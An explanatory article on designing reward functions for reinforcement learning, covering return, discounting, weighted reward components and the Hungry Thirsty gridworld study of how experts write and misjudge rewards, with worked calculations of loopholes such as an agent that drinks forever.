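# Helping experts design reward functions: guidance based on return and explanations by reward component

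## What a reward function tells an agent to do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have used it to play Go and poker, cool data centres and control robots. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces it. Textbook exercises supply the reward function, but in practice somebody has to write it, which is called reward design. To help designers, researchers have proposed rules and checks based on the total reward that a course of behaviour earns, and tools that break an agent's estimates down by the separate terms of the reward.

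### Rewards, return and Q-values

At each step, an agent is in a *state*, such as its cell in a maze or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. It takes an *action*, the environment changes to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, which may specify one action for each state or the probability of each action in that state. A single run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions.

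What the agent maximises is the sum of rewards over the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the *return*. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, define it in the standard way:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

Here τ is the trajectory, rₜ is the reward at step t (counting from zero), and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full however late it comes, and at γ = 0 only the first reward, r₀, counts.

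A small maze will serve as an example. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives a typical reward for one: +10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each step, −1 for hitting a wall. Suppose the agent takes two ordinary steps and reaches the goal on the third, that each move earns only one of these numbers, and that γ is 0.9. The return is

−0.1 + (0.9 × −0.1) + (0.81 × 10) = −0.1 − 0.09 + 8.1 = 7.91.

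Without discounting it would be 9.8.

Most environments and many policies involve chance, so the same policy can produce different trajectories from one run to the next. The agent therefore maximises the *expected* return, which is the average return over all the trajectories that might occur. For some rewards, this average has a plain meaning. In a board game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected return is the probability of winning.

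The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action there and then following the policy. Suppose that at the start of the maze the agent could also walk into a wall, lose 1 point, stay where it is, and then take the same three steps to the goal. The Q-value of walking into the wall would be −1 + 0.9 × 7.91, or about 6.12. The Q-value of stepping forward is 7.91, so an agent that compares the two actions will step forward. The wall penalty accounts for 1 point of the 1.79 gap, and the other 0.79 comes from getting everything else one step later. Because a Q-value combines all expected future rewards into one number, it is useful to the agent but rather hard for people to interpret.

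### A ranking of whole courses of behaviour

A reward function and a discount factor together rank all possible trajectories by return. Once the designer has settled where the agent starts, they also rank policies by expected return. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends that designers view a reward function this way and set learning aside for the moment. The ranking exists before training begins, and the learning algorithm only searches for the highest-ranked policy.

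Changing a single number can change the ranking, as one of Knox's examples with two candidates shows. From a state s, the agent can take a left loop or a right loop, each of which returns to s in two steps. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while the right loop gives 0 and then 2. With discount factor γ, one circuit is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the right loop is better only when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the right loop is worth 1.8, and at γ = 0.4 it is worth 0.8. Changing a reward can also change which loop is better. If γ stays at 0.9 and the left loop's first reward rises from 1 to 2, the left loop becomes better, at 2 to 1.8.

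Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best. Knox warns, however, that adding a constant to every reward is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure don't meet this condition. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes, adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then to never finish.

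Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which this is true. It starts from a person's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. These preferences must satisfy the four usual axioms of expected-utility theory: the person can compare any two options; the preferences are not circular; mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is preferred; and for any option ranked between two others, some gamble over those two is equally good. A fifth axiom requires that when the same step is added to the start of two histories, the strength of the preference between them shrinks by a factor that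 depends only on that step. Some reward function and discount reproduce the preferences if, and only if, all five axioms hold. The discount may have to vary from step to step, which the usual single γ does not allow.

This result concerns whether a suitable reward function exists. Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure that builds the reward from the preferences, but it needs the complete set of preferences as input, which no designer has written down. Designers have only a rough idea of good behaviour and must choose a few numbers for the reward function.

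### Two rewards for the same grid

Knox sets an exercise that shows how easy it is to get those few numbers wrong. The environment is a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. One cell is the goal, and the episode ends there. The agent should reach the goal in the shortest average time from any starting cell, and there is no discounting. The exercise is to choose the reward.

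One reward function that works gives −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. The return is then minus the time taken, so the policy with the shortest average time has the highest expected return. Another option gives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return is then the number of steps towards the goal, and the agent can't earn any more once it arrives. This can discourage it from arriving, although rewarding each good move looks reasonable and perhaps even more helpful. The table gives the returns of three trajectories that start four steps from the goal.

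| Trajectory | −1 per step | +1 per step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 4 steps | −4 | 4 |
| Wanders, reaches the goal in 10 steps | −10 | 7 |
| Paces to and fro for 100 steps, never arrives | −100 | 50 |

The two orders are opposite. Under the second reward, the wanderer gets a higher return than the direct route because it made seven moves towards the goal and three away, and the reward doesn't penalise moves away. An agent that maximises this return will avoid finishing whenever it can.

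Discounting does not fix the second reward at the values of the discount factor γ that people normally use. From the cell beside the goal, finishing gives a return of 1. Stepping back and forward forever gives γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the general fault as a common loophole in which the agent moves in circles, repeatedly collects reward for progress, and never reaches its destination.

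Knox also considers a repair that gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The return is then minus the number of wasted moves, and on an open board the direct route scores 0, the maximum. He still counts this reward as misaligned, because it encodes the designer's belief about which moves lead to the goal, and that belief may be wrong. If the designer judged "towards" by compass direction and a wall stands between the agent and the goal, an agent that pushes against the wall forever scores 0, while one that walks around it loses several points. A reward of −1 for every step doesn't depend on the direction of the move, so the shortest path around the wall still has the highest return.

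### Sums of components

Few practical tasks come down to a single quantity like time. Knox, Allievi and colleagues list what matters in driving: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The usual way to handle such a list is to score each item separately, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

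R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

Each Rᵢ is a *reward component* and each wᵢ is its weight. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem, the agent has to set a spacecraft down on a pad. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists its components as a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the main and side engines, and terms for staying upright, moving towards the pad, keeping the speed low and touching down with each leg. A component can be any function of the state and action, which makes a sum less restrictive than it sounds. People and programs also tend to write rewards as sums. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods in which language models write and revise rewards, notes that most reward functions in Python code are weighted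 sums. Shi and Knox (2026) defend the practice in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, arguing that a linear reward is easier to interpret and works with more methods.

Reward components that look sensible separately trade off against one another when they are added up. Knox's slides reproduce a reward for highway driving that Min and colleagues published in 2019. At each step the agent receives (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed in km/h, between 40 and 80. It loses 10 for a collision, gains 0.5 for overtaking and loses 0.25 for changing lane. Each term is defensible, but at 80 km/h the speed term adds 1 per step, so ten steps at top speed offset a collision, ignoring discounting. If a driver pulls out, overtakes and pulls back in, the two lane changes cancel the overtaking bonus. It is hard to tell from the formula whether Min and colleagues intended these trade-offs, and a reader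 who checks the terms one by one will not notice them.

### The reward function and the task metric

The *task metric* is the measure of success that the designer cares about. Booth and colleagues write it as a separate function M(τ) that scores a finished trajectory, for instance by whether the agent reached the goal. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, describes the resulting problem, which goes back to work by Lewis and colleagues in 2010. The designer searches for the reward function R whose trained policy does best on the metric, while the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return under R. The agent never has access to the metric, and it will accept any loss on the metric for a little more return.

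*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments that deliberately separate the agent's reward from the measure used to grade it. The agent receives −1 per step and, in several environments, +50 at a goal cell, but the experimenters grade it on a hidden performance function that also accounts for safety.

A designer can sometimes use the metric itself as the reward, as with −1 per step in the gridworld. Often, though, the metric is *sparse*, meaning that it is 1 on success and 0 at every other moment. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent has nothing to learn from until it receives a reward other than zero, and an agent that starts by acting at random may go a very long time without a success. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, such as the +1 for each step towards the goal, a practice known as *reward shaping*.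 In other cases the metric exists only as the designer's unwritten sense of what good behaviour would look like.

An agent can earn high reward without behaving as intended, even under rewards that researchers publish as standards for others to use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the walking and crawling rewards in HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were also authors on the paper, so the ratings are weak evidence on their own. But two policies that the authors wrote by hand earned comparable reward, and that result does not depend on the ratings. One policy hops along facing backwards, and the other rocks in place.

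Before training, a designer must predict which behaviour the sum of rewards will favour, over perhaps hundreds of steps and half a dozen components, and even experts often get this wrong. After training, they must work out which component caused the agent's behaviour. Suppose a lander hovers over the pad and never comes down. The crash penalty may be too heavy for an agent that still lands badly, or the reward for landing may be too small. The reward function may also be sound. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it explored too little, because its description of the state leaves out something it needs, or because its neural network is too small. An ordinary agent learns one Q-value for each action, and that single total does not show which of these problems is the cause.

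Designers need guidance while writing the reward function, and checks before training starts, to foresee which behaviour the summed reward will favour. They also need explanations of what the trained agent expects to gain or lose from each component, so that they can trace a behaviour back to its cause.

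## How experts design rewards and where they go wrong

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had each designed a reward function within the previous year. The respondents came from two US research universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies, and half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, training an agent on it, looking at the result and then changing the reward. The sample is small, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues found the same practice in every publication on autonomous driving that they surveyed.

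Respondents could choose several answers to most questions. Fifteen started from intuition about how the agent would learn, fifteen from a reward someone else had written, and only ten from a performance objective for the task. To judge a reward, eighteen watched the agent after training and fifteen plotted a performance metric. Two scored example trajectories, which was the only listed method that doesn't need a trained agent. Seven changed the reward because the agent found a loophole, and thirteen because its performance levelled off too low.

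### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

For their experiments, Booth and colleagues adapted Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The grid is small and has some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

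A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in a fixed order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The metric itself can serve as the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. The best policy under that reward is to go to the water when thirsty, then walk to the food and eat until thirsty again. A reward function with different numbers is valid if its best policy does equally well on the metric wherever the food and water are.

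### Overfitting a reward to one way of learning

Before studying people, Booth and colleagues checked whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm, or one setting of it, also works well with others. They built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. They left out any reward that gives at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for each of the two fed states, since the agent would then do best to stand at the water and drink. That left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, and counted the steps each agent spent fed over 2,000 episodes of training. They repeated this with three discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and two learning rates, which control how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

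The 5,196 reward functions ranked very differently when the discount factor or learning rate changed. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, it was 0.07. Leaving ties aside, two rewards picked at random kept their order between these settings about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other comparisons gave 0.04 and 0.12 for discount factors and 0.11 for learning rates.

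Neural-network algorithms take longer to train, so the team used only 107 rewards for them, all written by participants in the study of experts described below. The team compared Q-learning and three of these algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) in pairs. Five of the six pairs had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the correlation between PPO and A2C was somewhat higher, at 0.25.

Booth and colleagues call the problem *reward overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. They define it with two inequalities. Reward A is overfit to a set of learning contexts (combinations of algorithm, settings and environment) if there is some reward B for which both of these hold:

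- in that set of contexts, agents trained on A score higher on the task metric than agents trained on B;
- over the wider range of contexts, agents trained on A score lower than agents trained on B.

Two rewards from the experiment fit the definition. The table shows the average number of fed steps in a 400,000-step training run. Each average is the midpoint of the bounds that Booth and colleagues published for 1,000 runs.

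| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,100 | 9,900 | 54,500 |
| B: [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 60,100 | 98,700 | 79,400 |

If the wider range consists of these two discount factors in equal parts, A is overfit to γ = 0.99.

At γ = 0.5, the best policy under reward A is to stay thirsty and never set out for the food, a problem no learning algorithm could fix. Reward A subtracts 0.1 for each step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and only 0.05 when it is both. All the future meals from food nine steps away are worth less than 0.004, too little to make up for the larger penalty. Changing the discount factor has changed which behaviour earns the most reward, as it did with the two loops in the previous section. Booth and colleagues treat γ as a setting of the algorithm because practitioners often choose it for convenience. Their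 correlations across discount factors therefore mix rewards that are hard to learn from with rewards whose best policy has changed. Their comparison of four algorithms avoids this by keeping γ at 0.99.

Chance probably lowers the correlations too, because ten runs per reward leave some noise in every ranking. The paper doesn't report the correlation between two batches of runs under the same settings, which would show how much noise there is. Some of the most striking gaps shrank in further runs. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a million steps, but in 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large difference.

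One reward, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did work well across discount factors. It was the best of the 5,196 at γ = 0.99, and over 1,000 runs it matched or beat the best rewards for γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 at those discount factors. It is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and then reduced by 0.05. The subtraction is harmless here because every episode lasts 200 steps. The unmodified metric was also the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. At the higher learning rate, though, a quite different reward clearly beat the rescaled metric, so staying close to the metric doesn't guarantee fast learning. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and tuning another so that the agent learns.

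### Thirty experts, one hour each

In the second half of the work, 30 people each had an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Booth and colleagues recruited them at four US research universities. They defined an expert as anyone who had done research on RL methods, used RL in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. Seventeen participants were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each received $40, and those whose submissions produced the ten best agents received another $10.

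Participants chose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. While an agent trained, they could watch graphs of the task metric and of the return under their own reward, along with a map of where the agent spent its time. They had to think aloud, train at least three agents and submit their best combination after 55 minutes. The grid was 6×6 for the first 12 participants. After seeing them struggle, the researchers cut it to 4×4 for the other 18.

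Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, and only two people used only one. Nearly all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign that experts shape rewards even when they don't need to. But they also note that many algorithms solve this task faster with shaped rewards, and the bonus depended on cumulative performance, so participants had a reason to shape them.

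The researchers tested whether each submitted reward was valid using value iteration. This method computes the best policy directly, so a bad result can't be due to poor learning. They then compared that policy's score on the metric with the score of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1].

| Position of food and water | 6×6 grid | 4×4 grid | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners | 10 of 12 valid | 15 of 18 valid | 25 of 30 (83%) |
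| Opposite corners | 4 of 12 valid | 10 of 18 valid | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 experts submitted a reward that fails in at least one layout, even though the world has only four reward numbers and at most 36 cells.

Participant 23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and invalid when they are in opposite corners. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.5 on most steps. Eating gives 1, but in the 4×4 grid the food can be nine steps away, and the chance of reaching it before thirst returns is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Most trips fail, and even after a successful one the agent has a long walk back while thirsty, at −0.05 per step. When the food is three steps away, the chance rises to 73%, and the trip brings more reward than staying at the water.

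Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their rewards. These 22 had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using PPO, A2C and DDQN with fixed settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 fed steps, out of a million, under any of the three algorithms. Participant 20, for instance, discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

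This is a generous test, because a participant who tried four rewards gave the researchers nine chances to find a better one. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, the count fell to 11 of 24 (46%). Neither version of the test uses the algorithm the participant chose, so neither checks the first inequality in the definition, that the submitted reward does better where its designer tuned it. The researchers also asked for the best combination of reward and algorithm, so participants had no reason to care how their reward would do with a different algorithm.

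### What the experts were thinking

The researchers used thematic analysis of the transcripts to study how people chose their numbers. They gave each statement a short summary, or code, then grouped the 990 codes into 212 low-level themes and those into ten broad ones. People switched among approaches, including folklore ("I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important", said participant 25), intuition and guesswork. About half pointed to a specific fault in the agent's behaviour at least once before changing the reward.

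The most common habit, which Booth and colleagues found in 83% of participants at some point, was to judge how good each state is. Participant 28 gave −1 to the worst state (hungry and thirsty), 1 to the best, and −0.25 to being hungry but not thirsty, because it was not so bad. The remaining state got "some arbitrary small value". Participant 25 reasoned in the same way and submitted a reward under which the best policy is to drink forever, as the next section shows. Booth and colleagues call this approach myopic because it scores each moment separately and ignores how the rewards will add up. About 30% of participants did mention how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state.

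Knox and Stone reported a similar pattern in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by judging their behaviour as it happened, without writing a formula. Experts do the same when they write a formula, which suggests the habit isn't simply due to a lack of training.

### Does ranking states lead to invalid rewards?

In their results, Booth and colleagues attribute invalid rewards mainly to experts neglecting how reward accumulates. In their discussion, they call this myopic reading of reward "one candidate cause", which fits the evidence better.

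The paper doesn't compare the participants who ranked states with those who didn't, and its published percentages aren't enough to work out which group failed more often. If 25 participants ranked states and 16 submitted invalid rewards, at least nine of the 25 must have submitted valid ones. The failure rate among the 25 could be as high as 64% (16 people), with no failures among the other five, or as low as 44% (11 people), with all five of the others failing.

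The better argument for a link is that ranking states leaves the sizes of the rewards to guesswork. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, trained agents on pairs of rewards drawn mostly from the 2023 participants. Agents were fed for an average of 31.6 out of 200 steps with [−5, 0, 3.25, 5], but only 1.2 with [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5]. Both rewards put the four states in the same order, from hungry and thirsty up to neither, and differ only in whether being hungry but not thirsty earns 0 or 1.5. A designer who thinks only about which state is better has no way to choose between them, though a lucky or careful designer can still get the numbers right.

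Knowing about reward accumulation also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this mistake. Participant 23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", yet submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state and fails in exactly this way. Recognizing the risk is easier than working out whether 0.5 is too much when the food is nine steps away.

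Other features of the study could also have led to invalid rewards. Participants had to enter one number for each of four states, which made it natural to rank the states. The food and water moved to new corners each time someone trained an agent, and a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, which was the hard layout. If all placements were equally likely, a person who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing that layout, and could have submitted an invalid reward that had worked every time. The study used one small gridworld with a time limit, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. Most importantly, the researchers didn't teach any group to think about return, so we don't know whether that would have helped people write better rewards.

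### Newer studies of practitioners

Two later studies address the same difficulty, though neither repeats the experiment with 30 experts. Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a description of Hungry Thirsty and a ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips, and asked them to pick the better of two reward functions. With no other help, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. "Very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen", one participant wrote. The researchers used rewards that rank states by immediate goodness, so the 65% applies to pairs chosen to be confusing. Booth and Knox also worked on this study, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the practitioners found it difficult to judge reward functions even when they didn't have to invent them.

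Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied reward design in Lunar Lander, where the designer sets eight component weights. All 11 participants had used RL in academic or professional work and had a master's degree or a doctorate, which addresses the objection about students. They saw 15 pairs of landings, each marked with an expert's preference, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Five of them also saw the return that their current weights gave each landing. These five made 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six saw the returns and a score for agreement with the expert, which a later section describes, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts.

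The group of five is too small to give a reliable average. Its standard error was 20 percentage points, which is what you would get if one reward always succeeded and the other four never did. But these participants could see the returns the whole time, and most still seem to have ended up with weights that didn't work. The study had no comparison group without the returns, so it can't show whether displaying them helped.

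Trial and error also takes much longer in some fields than in others. A neural-network agent for Hungry Thirsty trains in three to eleven minutes. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in simulations of the human body using a computer interface, testing a single reward function typically takes 12 to 72 hours, and that novices have no general guidelines to follow. At that rate, testing the four rewards that Booth's participants tried within an hour would take two to twelve days.

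Some designers now use a language model to do the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 design choices for such systems, some from published methods and some new, and finds that only four clearly helped. It cites the difficulties that Booth and colleagues documented as a reason to doubt that human intuitions about revising rewards make good automated methods. Because the experiments tested programs, they provide little evidence about how people reason.

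### Two proposals that nobody had tested

Booth and colleagues' suggestions for future work include two ways to help reward designers, neither of which they tested. The first is guidance that "more directly reflects the RL optimization target of expected discounted return", so that people consider the discounted sum of rewards when they write a reward function. The second is explanations that show what each reward component contributes to the agent's estimates, for which they cite a 2019 method by Juozapaitis and colleagues.

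The case for guidance depends on the diagnosis that designers fail because they overlook how reward accumulates. The examples of Participant 23 and the Lunar Lander group suggest that a reminder alone would do little, and that useful guidance would need to include a way to calculate how large each number should be. Explanations by component depend less on the diagnosis. A designer who sees that the agent expects most of its return from standing at the water can spot the fault without having foreseen it, although only after training an agent. To test either aid, researchers would have to randomly assign designers to work with or without it and count the valid rewards each group writes.

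## Writing a reward from the return it should produce

Knox offers designers a way to calculate the numbers in a reward function. They first decide which finished trajectories are better or worse, and then look for per-step rewards that add up to that judgement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the simplest set of outcome variables that separates degrees of success and failure, and find a per-step version of each that adds up to its value over the whole trajectory.
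2. Combine these variables in a reward function with adjustable weights. Knox's advice is to "try a linear representation and stubbornly try to make it work".
3. Adjust the weights until expected return ranks the possible outcomes as the designer would.
4. Evaluate the result, and return to an earlier step whenever something new comes to light.

Knox presents this as a "sketch of possible best practices" and says the field has no actual best practices yet. He and MacGlashan also wrote a workshop paper on the subject, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (2024). His slides report no test of whether designers who follow the steps write better rewards.

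### Choosing outcomes and splitting them into steps

Shi and Knox have since worked out the first three steps in more detail. To find the outcomes, the designer lists every objective that comes to mind and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers reach a basic objective. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and roadworks are ways to save time, while avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes are ways to save money. Each basic objective then needs a measurable stand-in, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars. Some stand-ins are rough. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but that would also penalise a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone.

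Some outcomes are easy to write as a reward for each step. Time to the goal becomes a reward of −1 per step. In soccer, which Knox also mentions, the goal difference becomes +1 on each step when the team scores and −1 when it concedes. In Hungry Thirsty, the number of fed steps gives the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], with no weights to set.

Peak acceleration is harder because it is a maximum, and a return is a sum. The designer would have to add the highest acceleration so far to the state and penalise each step only by the amount it raises that maximum. Without discounting, those penalties add up to the peak.

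Designers can also find faults before any training by working out what a per-step term adds up to. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published a driving reward in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, and Knox reproduces it. One term multiplies the *change* in the car's overlap with the sidewalk by −2. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves. Over the whole trip the term adds up to zero, however long the car stayed there, unless discounting makes the later gain count for less. If the designer wanted to penalise time on the sidewalk, the term should have used the overlap itself. The speed term likewise rewards changes in speed, which cancel out if the car starts and finishes at rest.

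### Choosing components and weights

A list of outcomes is often longer than it needs to be, and Shi and Knox shorten it with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. For example, if fuel and tolls are the only causes of a trip's cost, the designer can measure those two and leave out the trip's cost. Given a cost for measuring each variable, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every outcome the designer cares about.

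This works well for money, because the total is the sum of fuel and tolls. It works less well for time, because a trip's time is distance divided by average speed, and no weighted sum of the two will reproduce that. The method also assumes that someone can say which variables cause which. And because it can replace an outcome with its causes, it may reward the agent for a means to the outcome instead of the outcome itself, as the next example shows.

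To set the weights, Shi and Knox ask the designer to compare pairs of imaginary trajectories. Suppose only time and money matter, with weights *w*ₜ per minute and *w*ₘ per dollar, and the designer prefers a 30-minute trip costing $10 to a 20-minute trip costing $16. The first trip must then have the higher return:

−30*w*ₜ − 10*w*ₘ > −20*w*ₜ − 16*w*ₘ, so *w*ₘ > 1.67*w*ₜ.

A dollar must therefore weigh at least 1.67 times as much as a minute. Each further question is designed to rule out a large share of the remaining possible weights, however the designer answers. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of components.

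The method skips any question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never contradict one another. It therefore cannot detect a mistake, and a single wrong answer permanently rules out the right weights. Shi and Knox cover only the process and its theory, leaving open how often real designers would answer wrongly.

### Participant 25's reward, worked through

Participant 25 in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] for Hungry Thirsty. The numbers apply, in order, to being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever. A designer can find this fault on paper by comparing the average reward per step from staying at the water with that from fetching food.

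The comparison below is an estimate. It ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that:

- whenever the agent isn't thirsty, it has a 10% chance of being thirsty after its next step, whatever it does;
- an agent fetching food takes the shortest path, turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, and otherwise eats until thirst returns.

An agent that stays at the water is thirsty for one step in 11 on average. Its average reward is (10 × 0.3 − 1) / 11, or about 0.18 per step.

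The table covers one round trip, from one drink to the next, for an agent that fetches food. It includes trips that fail because thirst returns on the way. The distances are the shortest and longest between food and water in the 4×4 grid.

| Average steps per round trip | Reward per step | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
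| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Total steps | | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Total reward | | 4.4 | −1.4 |
| **Average reward per step** | | **0.32** | **−0.08** |

When the food is three steps away, fetching it gives a return of 0.32, compared with 0.18 for staying. At nine steps, staying is clearly better. Repeating the calculation for other distances shows that the break-even point is between four and five steps.

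Under the task metric [0, 0, 1, 1], staying earns nothing, while fetching food earns 0.53 per step at the short distance and 0.23 at the long distance.

The calculation also shows which repairs would work. Reducing the 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty to 0 isn't enough, even though the agent collects that reward at the water. With food nine steps away, staying would then average −0.09 per step, against −0.20 for fetching food. The larger problem is the −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, which the agent receives on every step of the walk back to the water. Participant 5 noticed the same problem in their own reward. Giving both hungry states −1 removes the advantage of staying, which then averages −1 per step, against −0.58 for fetching food.

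Water is a means to eating in this task, but participant 25's reward made it worth having for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how little reward it takes to cause this problem. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, and on each step there it has a small chance of moving to an intermediate state. The intermediate state has reward −1 and leads to a goal state with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the intermediate state.

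Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. A circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer changes the reward for the intermediate state from −1 to 1, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, a circuit earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent will stay there and get −1 per step by the original reward, the worst average possible.

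Marklund and colleagues expect this whenever the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in a state that leads to them. Hungry Thirsty fits this description when the food is far away. But their proof covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work.

### Discounting as a design choice

A designer who works with returns also has to decide how much later rewards should count. Knox points out that RL practice uses two discount factors and that people often confuse them. One is part of the problem and determines how to score a policy, and so which policy is best. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually 0.99 or less when the agent uses a deep neural network. Lowering this setting makes learning more stable but moves the algorithm's objective further from the task's.

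To show what a discount factor γ means in practice, Knox calculates the number of steps it takes for a reward to fall to 10% of its full weight, which is log 0.1 / log γ. The table gives the results for steps of 0.1 seconds, which are common in autonomous driving.

| γ | 10% of full weight | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds | 69 seconds |
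| 0.999 | about 4 minutes | about 8 minutes | about 12 minutes |

At γ = 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds, a penalty of 100 for a crash one minute from now is discounted to only 0.24. The same γ would discount the penalty far less if each step lasted a second, so a designer who copies a discount factor from another project should also check that project's step length.

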